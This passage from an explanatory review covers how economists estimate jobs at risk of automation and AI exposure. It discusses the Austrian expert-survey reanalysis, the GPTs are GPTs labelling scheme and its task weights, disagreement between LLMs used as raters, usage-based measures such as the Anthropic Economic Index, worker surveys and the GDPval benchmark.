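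By 2018, the low estimates seemed to result simply from studying what individual workers did instead of whole occupations. Researchers who did this estimated that about a tenth of jobs were automatable, compared with about half for those who studied occupations.

### The Austrian test

Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, suspected that the choice of unit only partly explained the range. Earlier studies of Austria had produced estimates of 54%, 12% and 9%. These studies differed in both unit and statistical model, so the researchers varied each in turn while using the same experts and survey.

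A survey asked 35 people about roughly 100 common occupations. Of these people, 21 were academics and other machine-learning experts, and 14 were from Austrian companies. For each occupation, respondents answered yes or no to whether algorithms or mobile robots would substitute for its characteristic tasks "to a significant degree" within ten years. That is a looser test than the Oxford one, which required machines to be able to do every task.

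The researchers used the experts' answers in two models. For a yes/no model, they labelled an occupation 1 or 0 only if at least 75% of the experts agreed, which left 45 labelled occupations. For a fractional model, which accepts any value between 0 and 1, they used the share of experts who said yes. They then estimated how both measures related to 40 work tasks and to characteristics of the workers and firms. They fitted the models to data on German workers, because the Austrian survey lacked detailed occupational codes, and used them to predict scores for 2,051 Austrians. As before, a score above 70% meant high risk.

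| Statistical model | Agreement needed for a label | Whose tasks | Share at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 50% of experts | Individual workers | 24% |
| Yes/no | 75% of experts | Individual workers | 45% |
| Yes/no | 90% of experts | Individual workers | 57% |
| Fractional | None (average vote) | Individual workers | 12% |
| Fractional | None (average vote) | Median for the occupation | 20% |

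The last two rows show the effect of the unit. The share at high risk was 20% when the researchers gave everyone in an occupation the same typical tasks, and 12% when they used each worker's own tasks. The choice of statistical model had a much larger effect. With each worker's own tasks, the yes/no model gave 45% and the fractional model 12%. A second type of yes/no model gave 48%, so the high figure did not depend on one formula.

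The expert votes help explain this. Exactly 75% of the experts who answered said yes for general office clerks. The yes/no data coded these clerks as 1, which removed any sign that a quarter of the experts disagreed. The fractional data kept them at 0.75, barely above the cut-off, so any clerk whose tasks pointed to a slightly lower score fell out of the high-risk group. For accountants, 63% of the experts said yes, which was too few for a label, so the yes/no model was fitted without their votes on that job. A model fitted only to clear cases can easily separate the two sides, and it gives most people scores near 0% or 100%.

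Requiring stricter agreement made this worse. Going by the published votes, only about a dozen occupations kept a label at the 90% level, among them childcare workers and bookkeeping clerks. Those few clear cases produced the highest figure in the table. Changing the required level of agreement moved the result from 24% to 57%, even though the technology, the workers and the unit of analysis stayed the same.

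Lorenz and colleagues did not run the yes/no model with each occupation's median tasks, so their results don't show whether the unit would matter more in that model. Switching from one model to the other also changed the data, from 868 workers in labelled occupations to 1,658. The 33 points therefore reflect both changes. The eight points for the unit are far fewer than the 29 that Arntz and colleagues found for the United States, but the studies differed in country, experts and model, so there is no reason to expect the same result.

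Nedelkoska and Quintini used the Oxford yes/no labels for the 70 occupations and still arrived at 14%, so yes/no labels do not always lead to a high figure. One possible reason is that their model used only measures of the three obstacles, while the Austrian model used 40 tasks and many personal characteristics to separate the two groups. The less clearly a model can separate the groups, the more people it places in the middle of the risk range.

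Counting by occupation can give a higher or lower estimate than counting by individual worker, depending on whether the typical worker in an occupation scores above or below the cut-off for high risk. Suppose the cut-off is 70% and individual scores in an occupation range from 50% to 90%. If the typical worker scores 75%, an occupational count includes everyone, while an individual count includes only some of them. If the typical worker scores 65%, the occupational count includes nobody, while the individual count includes a few.

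Estimates also depend on what the score measures. In a German study that Lorenz and colleagues summarise, Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes calculated the share of routine tasks in each occupation and put 15% of workers at high risk. They analysed occupations, as the Oxford study did, but their figure was close to those from studies of individual workers. A high share of automatable tasks in an occupation differs from a high probability that every task in it is automatable.

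Lorenz and colleagues consider the lower figures more plausible, partly because the fractional model predicted the experts' views better on data not used to fit it. Its correlation was 0.68, compared with slightly above 0.6 for the yes/no models. This is weak evidence because the fractional model was predicting average votes, while the yes/no models were predicting labels. Neither correlation measures how well the experts predicted what machines would do.

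The ranking of occupations differed much less between the two models than the share of workers at high risk, meaning those above the 70% line. Under both models, clerical workers ranked at the top for risk and professionals, such as teachers and doctors, near the bottom.

### What happened to the high-risk occupations

A ranking of occupations by automation risk is easier to test against employment records than an estimate of the share of jobs at risk. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) compared employment growth across 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Total employment grew in every country, but within countries it grew by 6% in occupations at high risk of automation and by 18% in those at low risk.

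The result supports the ranking, because the occupations that researchers had marked as risky did grow more slowly. It does not confirm the 9%, 14% or 47% share. Seven years of growth cannot refute the 47% either, because Frey and Osborne set no date and predicted no job losses.

Slower growth in high-risk occupations may also have causes other than automation. Georgieff and Milanez found that workers with little education became even more concentrated in these occupations after 2012, yet their employment rate did not fall relative to that of other groups. This was mainly because the number of such workers shrank along with demand for them. Some of the slow growth could therefore reflect a smaller supply of workers, which the comparison cannot separate from the effect of automation.

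American evidence is less favourable to risk scores. Freeman and colleagues found that how automated or repetitive an occupation was in 2005 was only weakly related to how its employment changed over the next ten years. This does not contradict the OECD result, because they measured how automated the work already was, not how easily experts thought machines could take it over. But it does suggest that an occupation's current tasks are only of limited help in predicting how many people it will employ.

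### Frey and Osborne's reappraisal

A decade after their original paper, Frey and Osborne reviewed its mistakes in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024). In 2013 they had placed journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects at low risk of automation. By 2023, AI systems could write essays and computer code and produce images on request. They concluded that machines could now do many social tasks that take place online, and creative tasks that recombine existing ideas. They still expected people to keep work that depends on meeting in person, on radically new ideas, or on handling objects in unpredictable places. They did not give a new percentage of jobs at risk.

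Part of the reappraisal is now out of date. It expressed doubt that larger models would extend the scope of automation much without new breakthroughs, but later systems went well beyond those of 2023.

A finer unit of analysis could not have corrected the original mistake about creative and social work. Arntz and colleagues built their estimates on the Oxford scores, so they inherited the same view of what computers could not do. In the model based on the Austrian experts' answers from late 2017 and early 2018, writing reports makes a worker's job safer from automation. Within a few years, drafting reports was one of the most common uses of language models. The scores that researchers later designed for language models are based on new judgements about individual tasks.

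In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne also reply to their critics. They argue that counting the share of tasks that machines can do leads to flawed estimates, because engineers often automate work by reorganising it. Their example is the lamplighter, who carried a torch and a ladder to light gas lamps. The first electric lamps each had a switch, which made the job so easy that even children could do it on the way to school, and lamplighters faced more competition. Later, power companies controlled the lamps from substations and hardly needed lamplighters. Someone who had assessed the occupation by asking whether a machine could do each task, such as climbing the ladder, would have judged it safe.

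The argument weakens the evidence about bookkeeping clerks. Three quarters of them worked in groups or dealt with people face to face, which the critics took to mean that their jobs were hard to automate. But the survey did not record why clerks talked to people, and some of those conversations may exist only because of how firms organise their accounts. Asking a colleague in person for a missing receipt is a face-to-face task, but it disappears if receipts arrive electronically. Other conversations, such as explaining to a manager why a department has overspent, would still be necessary.

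## How tasks are scored for exposure to AI

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) scored each task in O*NET by whether access to a large language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for the task by at least half with no loss of quality. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their scores are still the most widely cited measure of exposure to AI, and many later measures adapt the same test.

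Equal quality means that the person who receives the work would not notice, or would not care, that a model had helped. The researchers call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They wanted a cut-off that raters could easily interpret, and they expected real savings to fall short of the raters' estimates. Under this threshold, a task on which a model saves 45% of the time scores the same as one on which it saves none. The score also does not distinguish automation, where the model replaces the worker, from augmentation, where it helps them.

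### The four labels

Raters had to imagine a system of early 2023. It could take in about 2,000 words and reply in text, and it knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied the facts. The worker using it had average expertise and a laptop. Raters gave each task one of four labels:

- **E0, no exposure.** The model cannot halve the time. One example is repairing equipment after an inspection, which takes hands. Tasks that need a lot of contact in person also go here.
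- **E1, direct exposure.** A chatbot alone can halve the time. This covers writing and editing text or code, translating, and summarising documents of medium length.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** A chatbot alone is not enough, but a rater can easily imagine software built on it that would be, such as a tool that searches a company's own files.
- **E3, exposure through images.** The worker also needs a system that can read or create images. The researchers counted E3 as E2 in all their results.

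The E2 label depends on how much change in working practices a rater is willing to imagine. For example, the researchers labelled negotiating contracts E2 because each side could dictate its position and a model could help to settle the dispute, but they added that many people would have to agree to work this way.

The human raters were the researchers and people experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models. They knew the models well but were less familiar with most of the occupations. They mainly labelled O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities, usually without knowing which occupation an activity came from. Several occupations can share an activity, as with "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which covers both the casino cashier who cashes a customer's cheque and the online merchant who emails a confirmation. GPT-4 separately labelled all 19,265 tasks and was given the occupation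 for each.

Human raters and GPT-4 agreed about 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed. Both labeled only about 15% of tasks directly exposed, so two raters assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels was 0.22, compared with 0.65 for the broader question of whether a task was exposed at all, with or without added software.

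### From labels to the 80% and 19%

The researchers combined the labels into three measures for each occupation, named after Greek letters:

α (alpha) = share of tasks labelled E1

β (beta) = share labelled E1 + 0.5 × share labelled E2

ζ (zeta) = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

In most of their results, O*NET's core tasks count twice as much as its supplemental ones. Using the human labels, the average occupation scored 14% on α, 30% on β and 46% on ζ.

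The two famous figures, both based on β, are that about 80% of American workers were in occupations that scored at least 10% and 19% were in occupations that scored over 50%. Only 3% of workers were in occupations that scored over 50% on α, compared with 49% on ζ. The version of *GPTs are GPTs* later published in *Science* puts the share of jobs above 50% at 1.8% with simple access to a model and just over 46% counting added software.

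Like Frey and Osborne's 47%, the 19% is the share of workers in occupations that score at or above a cut-off, in this case a β of 50%. People usually report it as the share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed, which is not quite the same. An occupation scores 50% if a chatbot can speed up half its tasks and nothing can speed up the rest, but also if all its tasks could be sped up only with software that nobody has built yet.

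### One occupation, scored three ways

The five accounting tasks quoted earlier from O*NET show how the arithmetic works. The labels, frequencies, hours and split between core and supplemental tasks are invented for this example.

| Task | Label | Status | Times a year | Hours each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process invoices | E2 | Core | 104 | 1 |
| Prepare adjusting journal entries | E1 | Core | 24 | 10 |
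| Examine inventory | E0 | Supplemental | 4 | 8 |
| Confer with company officials | E0 | Core | 260 | 0.5 |
| Supervise auditing | E2 | Supplemental | 24 | 4 |

With core tasks counting double, the weights are 2, 2, 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 8. The β score is then

(2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) / 8 = 3.5 / 8 = 44%

If tasks are weighted instead by how often the accountant does them, the daily conversations count most and β falls to 21%. If they are weighted by the hours they take, the long sessions on journal entries count most and β rises to 56%.

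| Weight given to each task | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks count double | 25% | 44% | 63% |
| Times a year | 6% | 21% | 37% |
| Hours a year | 40% | 56% | 73% |

The software and the labels are the same in every row, but β is above 50% only in the last row. That result would add every accountant in the country to the count of highly exposed workers.

Eloundou and colleagues noticed a sign of this problem in their own results. Barbers scored fairly high on exposure, presumably because the scoring gave too much weight to their paperwork relative to cutting hair.

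Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, derived better task weights from data that O*NET already collects. O*NET asks workers whether they do a task and, if so, how often. The two MIT researchers converted the answers into yearly counts, from 1 for the least frequent category to 2,080 for "hourly or more". They averaged each task's counts over everyone in the occupation, using zero for people who never do the task, and divided that average by the sum of the averages for all the occupation's tasks. The resulting shares add up to 100%.

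By this measure, the top three tasks make up about 31% of the work in an average occupation. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so three would make up 16% if all tasks had equal weight. Under this measure's weights, tasks exposed to software built on language models account for about 42% of employment and 52% of the wage bill. The wage share is higher because better-paid people do more of these tasks.

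O*NET does not record how long a task takes, so Bouquet and Sheffi assume that, within an occupation, each time a task is done takes equally long. Their shares correspond to the "times a year" row in the table, not the "hours a year" row. They acknowledge that this can underweight rare tasks that take days of concentration, and they tested other assumptions about duration. The frequency data cover only about 12,500 of O*NET's roughly 18,000 tasks.

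### How earlier measures differ

Researchers used several methods to score occupations for exposure to AI before language models became popular. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked progress in AI to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with the wording of tasks, so an occupation scored high if its tasks resembled what inventors were patenting. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock wrote criteria for judging whether an activity was suitable for machine learning. Of these methods, theirs is closest to that of *GPTs are GPTs*, which Rock also co-wrote.

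Different scoring methods also give different results. Eloundou and colleagues found that the older measures and pay together explained between 60% and 73% of the differences between occupations in their own scores. Their scores rose with scores for suitability for machine learning, had almost no separate relationship with the ability-based scores, and had a negative one with Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Eloundou and colleagues attribute the negative relationship to physical work, which language models barely affect.

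Abilities are the coarsest of these starting points. Two occupations that need the same abilities get the same score even if their workers use those abilities for different tasks. Autor saw this problem in treating skills as if they were output.

### Rerunning the test with newer models

The 2023 scores describe a system that could not search the web or read a long contract, but researchers and policymakers still use them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces the scores through studies published between 2024 and 2026. Cohere (2026), the AI company where Lund, Euyang and colleagues work, reports that the scores have appeared in government reports and US Senate proposals. Lund and colleagues note that Eloundou and colleagues stated the limits of their method clearly, but that people who use the scores do not always mention those limits.

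Exposure scores depend on which AI model assigns them, so switching to a newer model may not settle how exposed a task is. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 identical tasks and instructions and compared their scores with those of the original GPT-4. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement between models fell as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the averages ranged from 14% to 51% of an occupation's tasks. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51% that way.

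Scores for individual occupations varied even more. GPT-4 scored economists' exposure at 10%, GPT-5 at just over 50% and Claude at 80%, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*. Part of the rise after GPT-4 could be legitimate if the newer models assumed that newer AI systems could do more. But progress in AI cannot explain why Claude 4.5 rated accountants highly exposed while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower, since both models came out in 2025.

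The choice of model also affected estimates of AI's effect on employment, some of which changed sign. Yin and colleagues conclude that the method is circular, because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. They advise researchers to report results from several models. Yin's later article and the paper's summary describe the spread between models in different units. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes the 14–51% as the share of *occupations* with high direct exposure, whereas the summary describes the 3.6-fold spread as a difference in average exposure.

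Newer models sometimes agree more closely. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores how far AI could learn each task by reinforcement learning, which is training through trial and reward. Three models from 2026 scored 17,951 tasks using the same criteria, and their average scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. These criteria differed from those of the 2023 test, so it is unclear whether better models or better instructions explain the closer agreement. The agreement also doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

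The same study's occupation scores correlate at about 0.91 with the β scores of 2023. Once physical tasks are screened out, the correlation drops to about 0.4. So both sets of scores rate a stonemason as less exposed than a copywriter, but they agree much less on how desk jobs rank.

### American task lists

Every score built on O*NET also inherits its faults. The lists describe American workplaces in English, and researchers elsewhere have to match their countries' occupations to the American ones. Lund and colleagues describe a Danish study of chatbots that could cover only occupations with a clean match. O*NET also has no separate category for data workers, the people who label and check the data used to train AI, many of them in poorer countries.

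O*NET's staff have re-rated, dropped and added tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023. But a task's exposure score from 2023 stays the same unless someone rescores the task, and a new task has no score until someone rates it. The Stanford interviews described earlier suggest that much work is never scored.

Researchers at the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, started from a different list, made up of 29,753 tasks in Polish occupational data, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,640 workers to judge how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to predict scores for the rest. Unlike the 2023 ratings, these scores draw on workers' own judgments.

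Murugan and colleagues combined the resulting scores with employment data for 141 countries. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, with its large financial sector. The share of white-collar workers alone explained 91% of the variation between countries. This is partly because the method assumes that an occupation involves the same work everywhere, as did the studies that applied Frey and Osborne's American scores to other countries.

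*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) scores the tasks that individual workers report in a British survey, so two people in the same occupation can have different scores. Arntz and colleagues took the same step with the Oxford scores, but this paper uses new judgements about tasks.

### Scores built from evidence

Repeating the 2023 test gives unstable answers partly because the model labels tasks without outside evidence. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found that changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, changed the label for more than 20% of tasks.

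One paper proposes giving the model evidence for each task. A search system retrieves relevant passages from about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research summaries, and the model also sees facts about the occupation, such as how much of the work happens face to face. With this evidence, changing the model's temperature altered fewer than 1.6% of labels. The labels can still be wrong, because news reports may exaggerate what AI can do. The paper reports that judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of disputed cases.

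In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) built an index that anyone can recompute, then varied its design to see how much the results changed. They did not rely on comparisons like those in their earlier paper, because they had selected those cases rather than drawing them at random. Seven models that anyone can download labelled 18,796 tasks for exposure to a 2026 system that can browse the web, plan, and work in ordinary office software. The index weights tasks by Bouquet and Sheffi's shares.

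Each model had to split a task into two to five parts and choose the label according to the part that took the most time, so a doctor's examination of a child does not count as exposed just because AI can write up the notes. In the version of the index adjusted to records of how people use the chatbot Claude, the score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 in the 2023 scores to 0.05, and the score for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. Scores rose from 0.50 to 0.89 for market research analysts and from 0.53 to 0.86 for paralegals.

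The new models were, if anything, readier than GPT-4 to say that a chatbot alone could speed up a task. They differed over tasks that would need more software or vision. GPT-4 had put 41% of tasks in these categories, and the new models put 12–24% there. So the total depends on how much credit such tasks get. Eloundou and colleagues gave them half. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of American workers in occupations that score above 0.5, with credit ranging from none to full:

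| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks | 2023 scores (GPT-4) | New index, evidence only | New index, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 (usual) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

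The number of exposed workers in the 2023 column ranges from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, a thirteenfold difference, even though the labels stay the same. This range is wider than the one between the models of Yin and colleagues, although the two ranges measure different things. The 2023 scores give the smallest number of exposed workers at low credit and the largest at high credit.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give software that does not yet exist, because the answer depends on the purpose of the index. Someone who wants to know which workers could use AI this month should give it little or no credit, while someone planning a four-year degree course has reason to give it more.

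Scores also depend on the evidence the models receive. When the researchers removed the passages, the facts about the occupation and the instruction to split up tasks, the same seven models put 69.0 million workers above 0.5, up from 39.0 million. Because they removed all three together, the experiment cannot show which one made the difference. The evidence mostly lowered the scores and did not improve the models' ranking of tasks. Without it, the models distinguished physical from non-physical tasks at least as well.

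The new index also has weaknesses. Its small models had to judge systems larger than themselves. Its news comes from English-language outlets that write more about offices than building sites, so a low score for manual work may only reflect a lack of coverage. No outside group with experience of the occupations has checked the labels.

The rule about the longest part of a task also leaves out real uses. In the version adjusted to Claude use, 24% of the tasks people demonstrably use Claude for still got the label E0. Many of these tasks involve some drafting but consist mostly of other work. A low score here means that AI probably cannot halve the time a task takes, though it may still help.

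These choices affect who would get help if a government used the index to direct retraining. The share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 4.7% in the 2023 scores to 0.5% in the version adjusted to Claude use. Among the highest-paid fifth, the share rose from 34% to 38%. The researchers recommend the evidence-only version for describing what AI can do, because people who use Claude tend to have well-paid office jobs.

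Other replacements change different parts of the method. Lund and colleagues describe an index by Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee that scores occupations at five stages of AI, from narrow machine learning to agents, so that researchers can follow exposure over time. Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro combined several existing scores after finding that they were only weakly correlated and sometimes gave opposite results. Other researchers test AI on real work or study how tasks depend on one another.

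### Exposure is not displacement

Eloundou and colleagues warned that a high score does not mean AI can fully automate an occupation's tasks. They also did not predict when or whether employers would use the technology. Mouchel and colleagues likewise noted that exposure is not the same as displacement.

Readers often miss the warning that exposure scores are not forecasts of job losses. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a dashboard as a weekend project that ranked major occupations by exposure to AI. It spread quickly on X, where people took it as a forecast of job losses. Imas and Shukla recount in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that Karpathy then explained that the ranking came from a language model's quick estimate of how digital each occupation was, and was never a serious forecast of which occupations would shrink. The project's website had carried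 the same caveat from the start.

Under the 2023 test, a job can be "80% exposed" even if AI would free only 40% of its hours. Imas and Shukla write that people who hear the phrase imagine 80% of the job disappearing. The test counts a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. If a chatbot alone could do that for tasks that fill 80% of an accountant's 40-hour week, it would free at least 16 hours. The score would be 80% whether the accountant used those hours to take on more clients or the firm managed with fewer accountants.

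## What usage records and performance tests add to the scores

Exposure scores record what raters think AI could do. Researchers can also observe what people and AI systems do. Some match people's chatbot requests to O*NET tasks, some survey workers about their use of AI, and some give AI systems paid work and have people judge the results. These methods count conversations, workers and finished pieces of work respectively, so they can give different answers about the same occupation.

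### Matching conversations to tasks

Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of datasets on what people use its chatbot Claude for. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes how it works. Software converts each anonymised conversation and each O*NET task statement into numbers that represent its meaning, then assigns the conversation to the task closest in meaning. An occupation's share of use is the share of conversations that match its tasks. If someone pastes in receipts and asks for the bookkeeping entries, the conversation might count towards an accountant's task, whether the person is an accountant, a student or a café owner.

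The Index also sorts conversations by how the person and Claude divide the work. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* counts a conversation as automation when the person contributes little or nothing beyond the request, for example by giving a single instruction to translate a document or by asking for a more casual tone in a draft. It counts a conversation as augmentation when the person works through the task with Claude, uses it to learn, or has it check their own work. In Anthropic's first report, from February 2025, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation. In a sample from November 2025, 52% were augmentation and 45% were automation.

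These labels describe the conversation, not its effect on anyone's job. If a translator has Claude write a first draft with one instruction, then spends an hour correcting it elsewhere, the conversation still counts as automation.

In Microsoft's study *Working with AI*, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 anonymised conversations from 2024 with the company's Copilot chatbot. They matched the conversations to O*NET's broader work activities and classified each one twice, once by what the user was trying to do and once by what the AI did. If a user asks how to print a document, for example, the user is trying to operate office equipment, while the AI is teaching someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

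One conversation can therefore be relevant to two occupations. Answering the request about printing helps an office clerk and does a small part of a help-desk worker's job. A method that assigns each conversation to a single task will miss one of these occupations.

### Observed exposure

Two economists at Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, combined the Index with the 2023 exposure scores in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* (2026). They call the result observed exposure. It is meant to show which of the tasks that a language model could speed up already see automated use at work. Mouchel and colleagues write out the score for each task, which in words is

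task score = (1 if Claude has at least 100 work-related uses for it, otherwise 0) × (1 if β is at least 0.5, otherwise 0) × automation weight

The automation weight runs from 0.5, for tasks people only use Claude to help with, to 1, for tasks Claude does with little human input. An occupation's observed exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time each task takes. Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate those times.

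The invented accountant from the earlier example spends 602 hours a year on five tasks and has a β of 56% when tasks count by hours. Suppose companies have Claude process invoices automatically (104 hours), accountants prepare journal entries together with Claude (240 hours), and too few people use it to supervise audits for that task to count. Then

observed exposure = (104 × 1 + 240 × 0.5) / 602 = 37%

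If companies later automate the journal entries too, the figure rises to 57%, even if the AI has not improved. That is slightly above β, because β counts a task that needs extra software at half weight, while observed exposure counts it at full weight once companies automate it.

Across the economy, observed exposure is far below β. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of the work is within reach of a language model as measured by β, but Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and dishwashers, were in occupations with no coverage.

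Some of the gap between 94% and 33% is work that AI could do but does not yet do. For example, Massenkoff and McCrory found no Claude use for authorising drug refills, which the 2023 raters marked as fully exposed. Legal restrictions, missing software or the need for a person to check the result could explain such cases. Some of the gap may also reflect use of other AI tools, because the records cover only Claude. Mouchel and colleagues point out that lawyers may rely on specialised legal services.

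Coverage can also overstate how much people use AI. A task counts as covered for everyone in an occupation once it reaches 100 uses, about 0.0025% of the traffic. Claude can therefore "cover" a third of the work in computing occupations even if most workers in them never use it.

The 2023 scores predicted fairly well which tasks people would bring to Claude. Tasks that raters thought a model could speed up, with or without extra software, accounted for 97% of use. The formula for observed exposure discards the other 3%, which went to tasks with a β of zero, so it can show where the 2023 raters were too optimistic but not where they were too pessimistic. Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6% of the tasks they matched had a score above zero. A zero may mean that AI cannot do the task, that people have been slow to try it, or that they use another product.

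Massenkoff and McCrory checked their measure against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024–2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, while β alone had no such relationship. This is modest support for their measure, since the projections are forecasts.

### Whose conversations the records contain

Claude's users are not representative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut compared each occupational group's share of conversations with its share of employment. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment, but their tasks match 32% of conversations on consumer versions of Claude and 52% of enterprise conversations. Food preparation occupations make up 8.8% of employment, but their tasks match 0.7% of conversations. Across the 22 major groups, the highest ratio of conversation share to employment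 share was 72 times the lowest.

An occupation's score therefore depends partly on what AI can do for it and partly on how many people like those in it use the product. Collecting more conversations does not correct for this, because they come from the same kind of user. A new coding tool or a change in price can also move the scores. When Yin and Ogut reweighted conversations to match the workforce, the link between observed exposure and the official projections shrank by 45%.

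The choice of weights can change which occupations receive retraining money. In a hypothetical exercise that divided a $10 billion fund among the occupations ranked as most exposed, weighting by platform use sent 39% of the money to occupations that the workforce weights did not identify as exposed.

Yin and Ogut conclude that usage records provide more information about augmentation among current users than about substitution in the workforce. A clerk replaced by software no longer sends requests, so the person most affected is missing from the data. If that software runs on Claude, its traffic may be recorded, but the traffic doesn't identify whose work the software replaced.

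### What workers report

A survey can include people who never use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used a national online survey of American workers. Nobody would answer questions about thousands of tasks, so the researchers first established each person's detailed occupation. They then showed the person the ten most important work activities that O*NET lists for it, and asked which of these the person regularly did and which they had used generative AI to help with. From four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 they calculated, for each task,

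adoption rate = workers who use AI for the task / workers who do the task

The rate counts someone who used AI for a task a few times the same as someone who uses it all day. It also depends on people noticing that a product contains AI, and it misses work that O*NET does not list. But unlike chat records, it has a proper denominator.

Bick and colleagues compared adoption with several exposure scores, including the 2023 scores. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks.

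Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their scores would suggest, perhaps because they have modest technical skills or because compliance and data privacy rules limit their use of it. Some occupations with low scores have high adoption, and these tend to be ones in which people have a lot of control over their work. People who can decide how to do a task, and who gain from finishing more of it, have both the freedom and a reason to try AI, which scores based only on the task don't measure.

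The survey's task-level results also differ from those in the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot chat records. When the researchers compared the four sources, no two had a correlation as high as 0.4. The chat sources disagree with each other partly because different people use each product, but Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how software assigns chats to tasks.

An O*NET task usually combines a basic activity with the purpose it serves in an occupation. When an accountant asks a chatbot to tidy the wording of an audit report, the task is preparing an audit report, but the classifier labels it as editing text because its input is the conversation and usually doesn't include the user's occupation. As a result, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers.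 The ten most common tasks account for 46–61% of use in the chat records, compared with 22% in the survey.

Anthropic's data support the same conclusion. In April 2026 the company surveyed a sample of Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their usage. Managers were 23% of respondents, but tasks belonging to management occupations were only 4% of sessions. The managers were mostly using Claude for tasks that O*NET lists under other occupations, so observed exposure credits that use to those occupations.

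Anthropic also asked these users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were typically higher than their occupation's observed exposure and lower than its β. People with at least 15 years of experience gave shares about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. More than a third of all respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The respondents are frequent users of one product, so these percentages probably do not apply to the workforce as a whole.

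Bick and colleagues found that people use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but that within most of those occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use it. One accountant may use AI to prepare journal entries while a colleague does not. Both have the same occupation score and the same task score, so measuring AI's effects on its users requires observing individual workers.

### Testing AI on deliverables and on whole projects

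How much people use AI for a kind of work does not show whether AI can do that work or how well. To find out, researchers give AI systems the work and judge the results.

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, tests AI models on single deliverables, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts from the same occupation compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4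 in March 2026.

There is some dispute over which work such a test should include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose domains by their share of GDP or from the O*NET classification. Their own benchmark covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, where they think the strongest models will matter most. That is a reasonable way to track the best models, but a test meant to measure effects on employment also has to include ordinary work, even if little of it justifies paying for the most expensive model.

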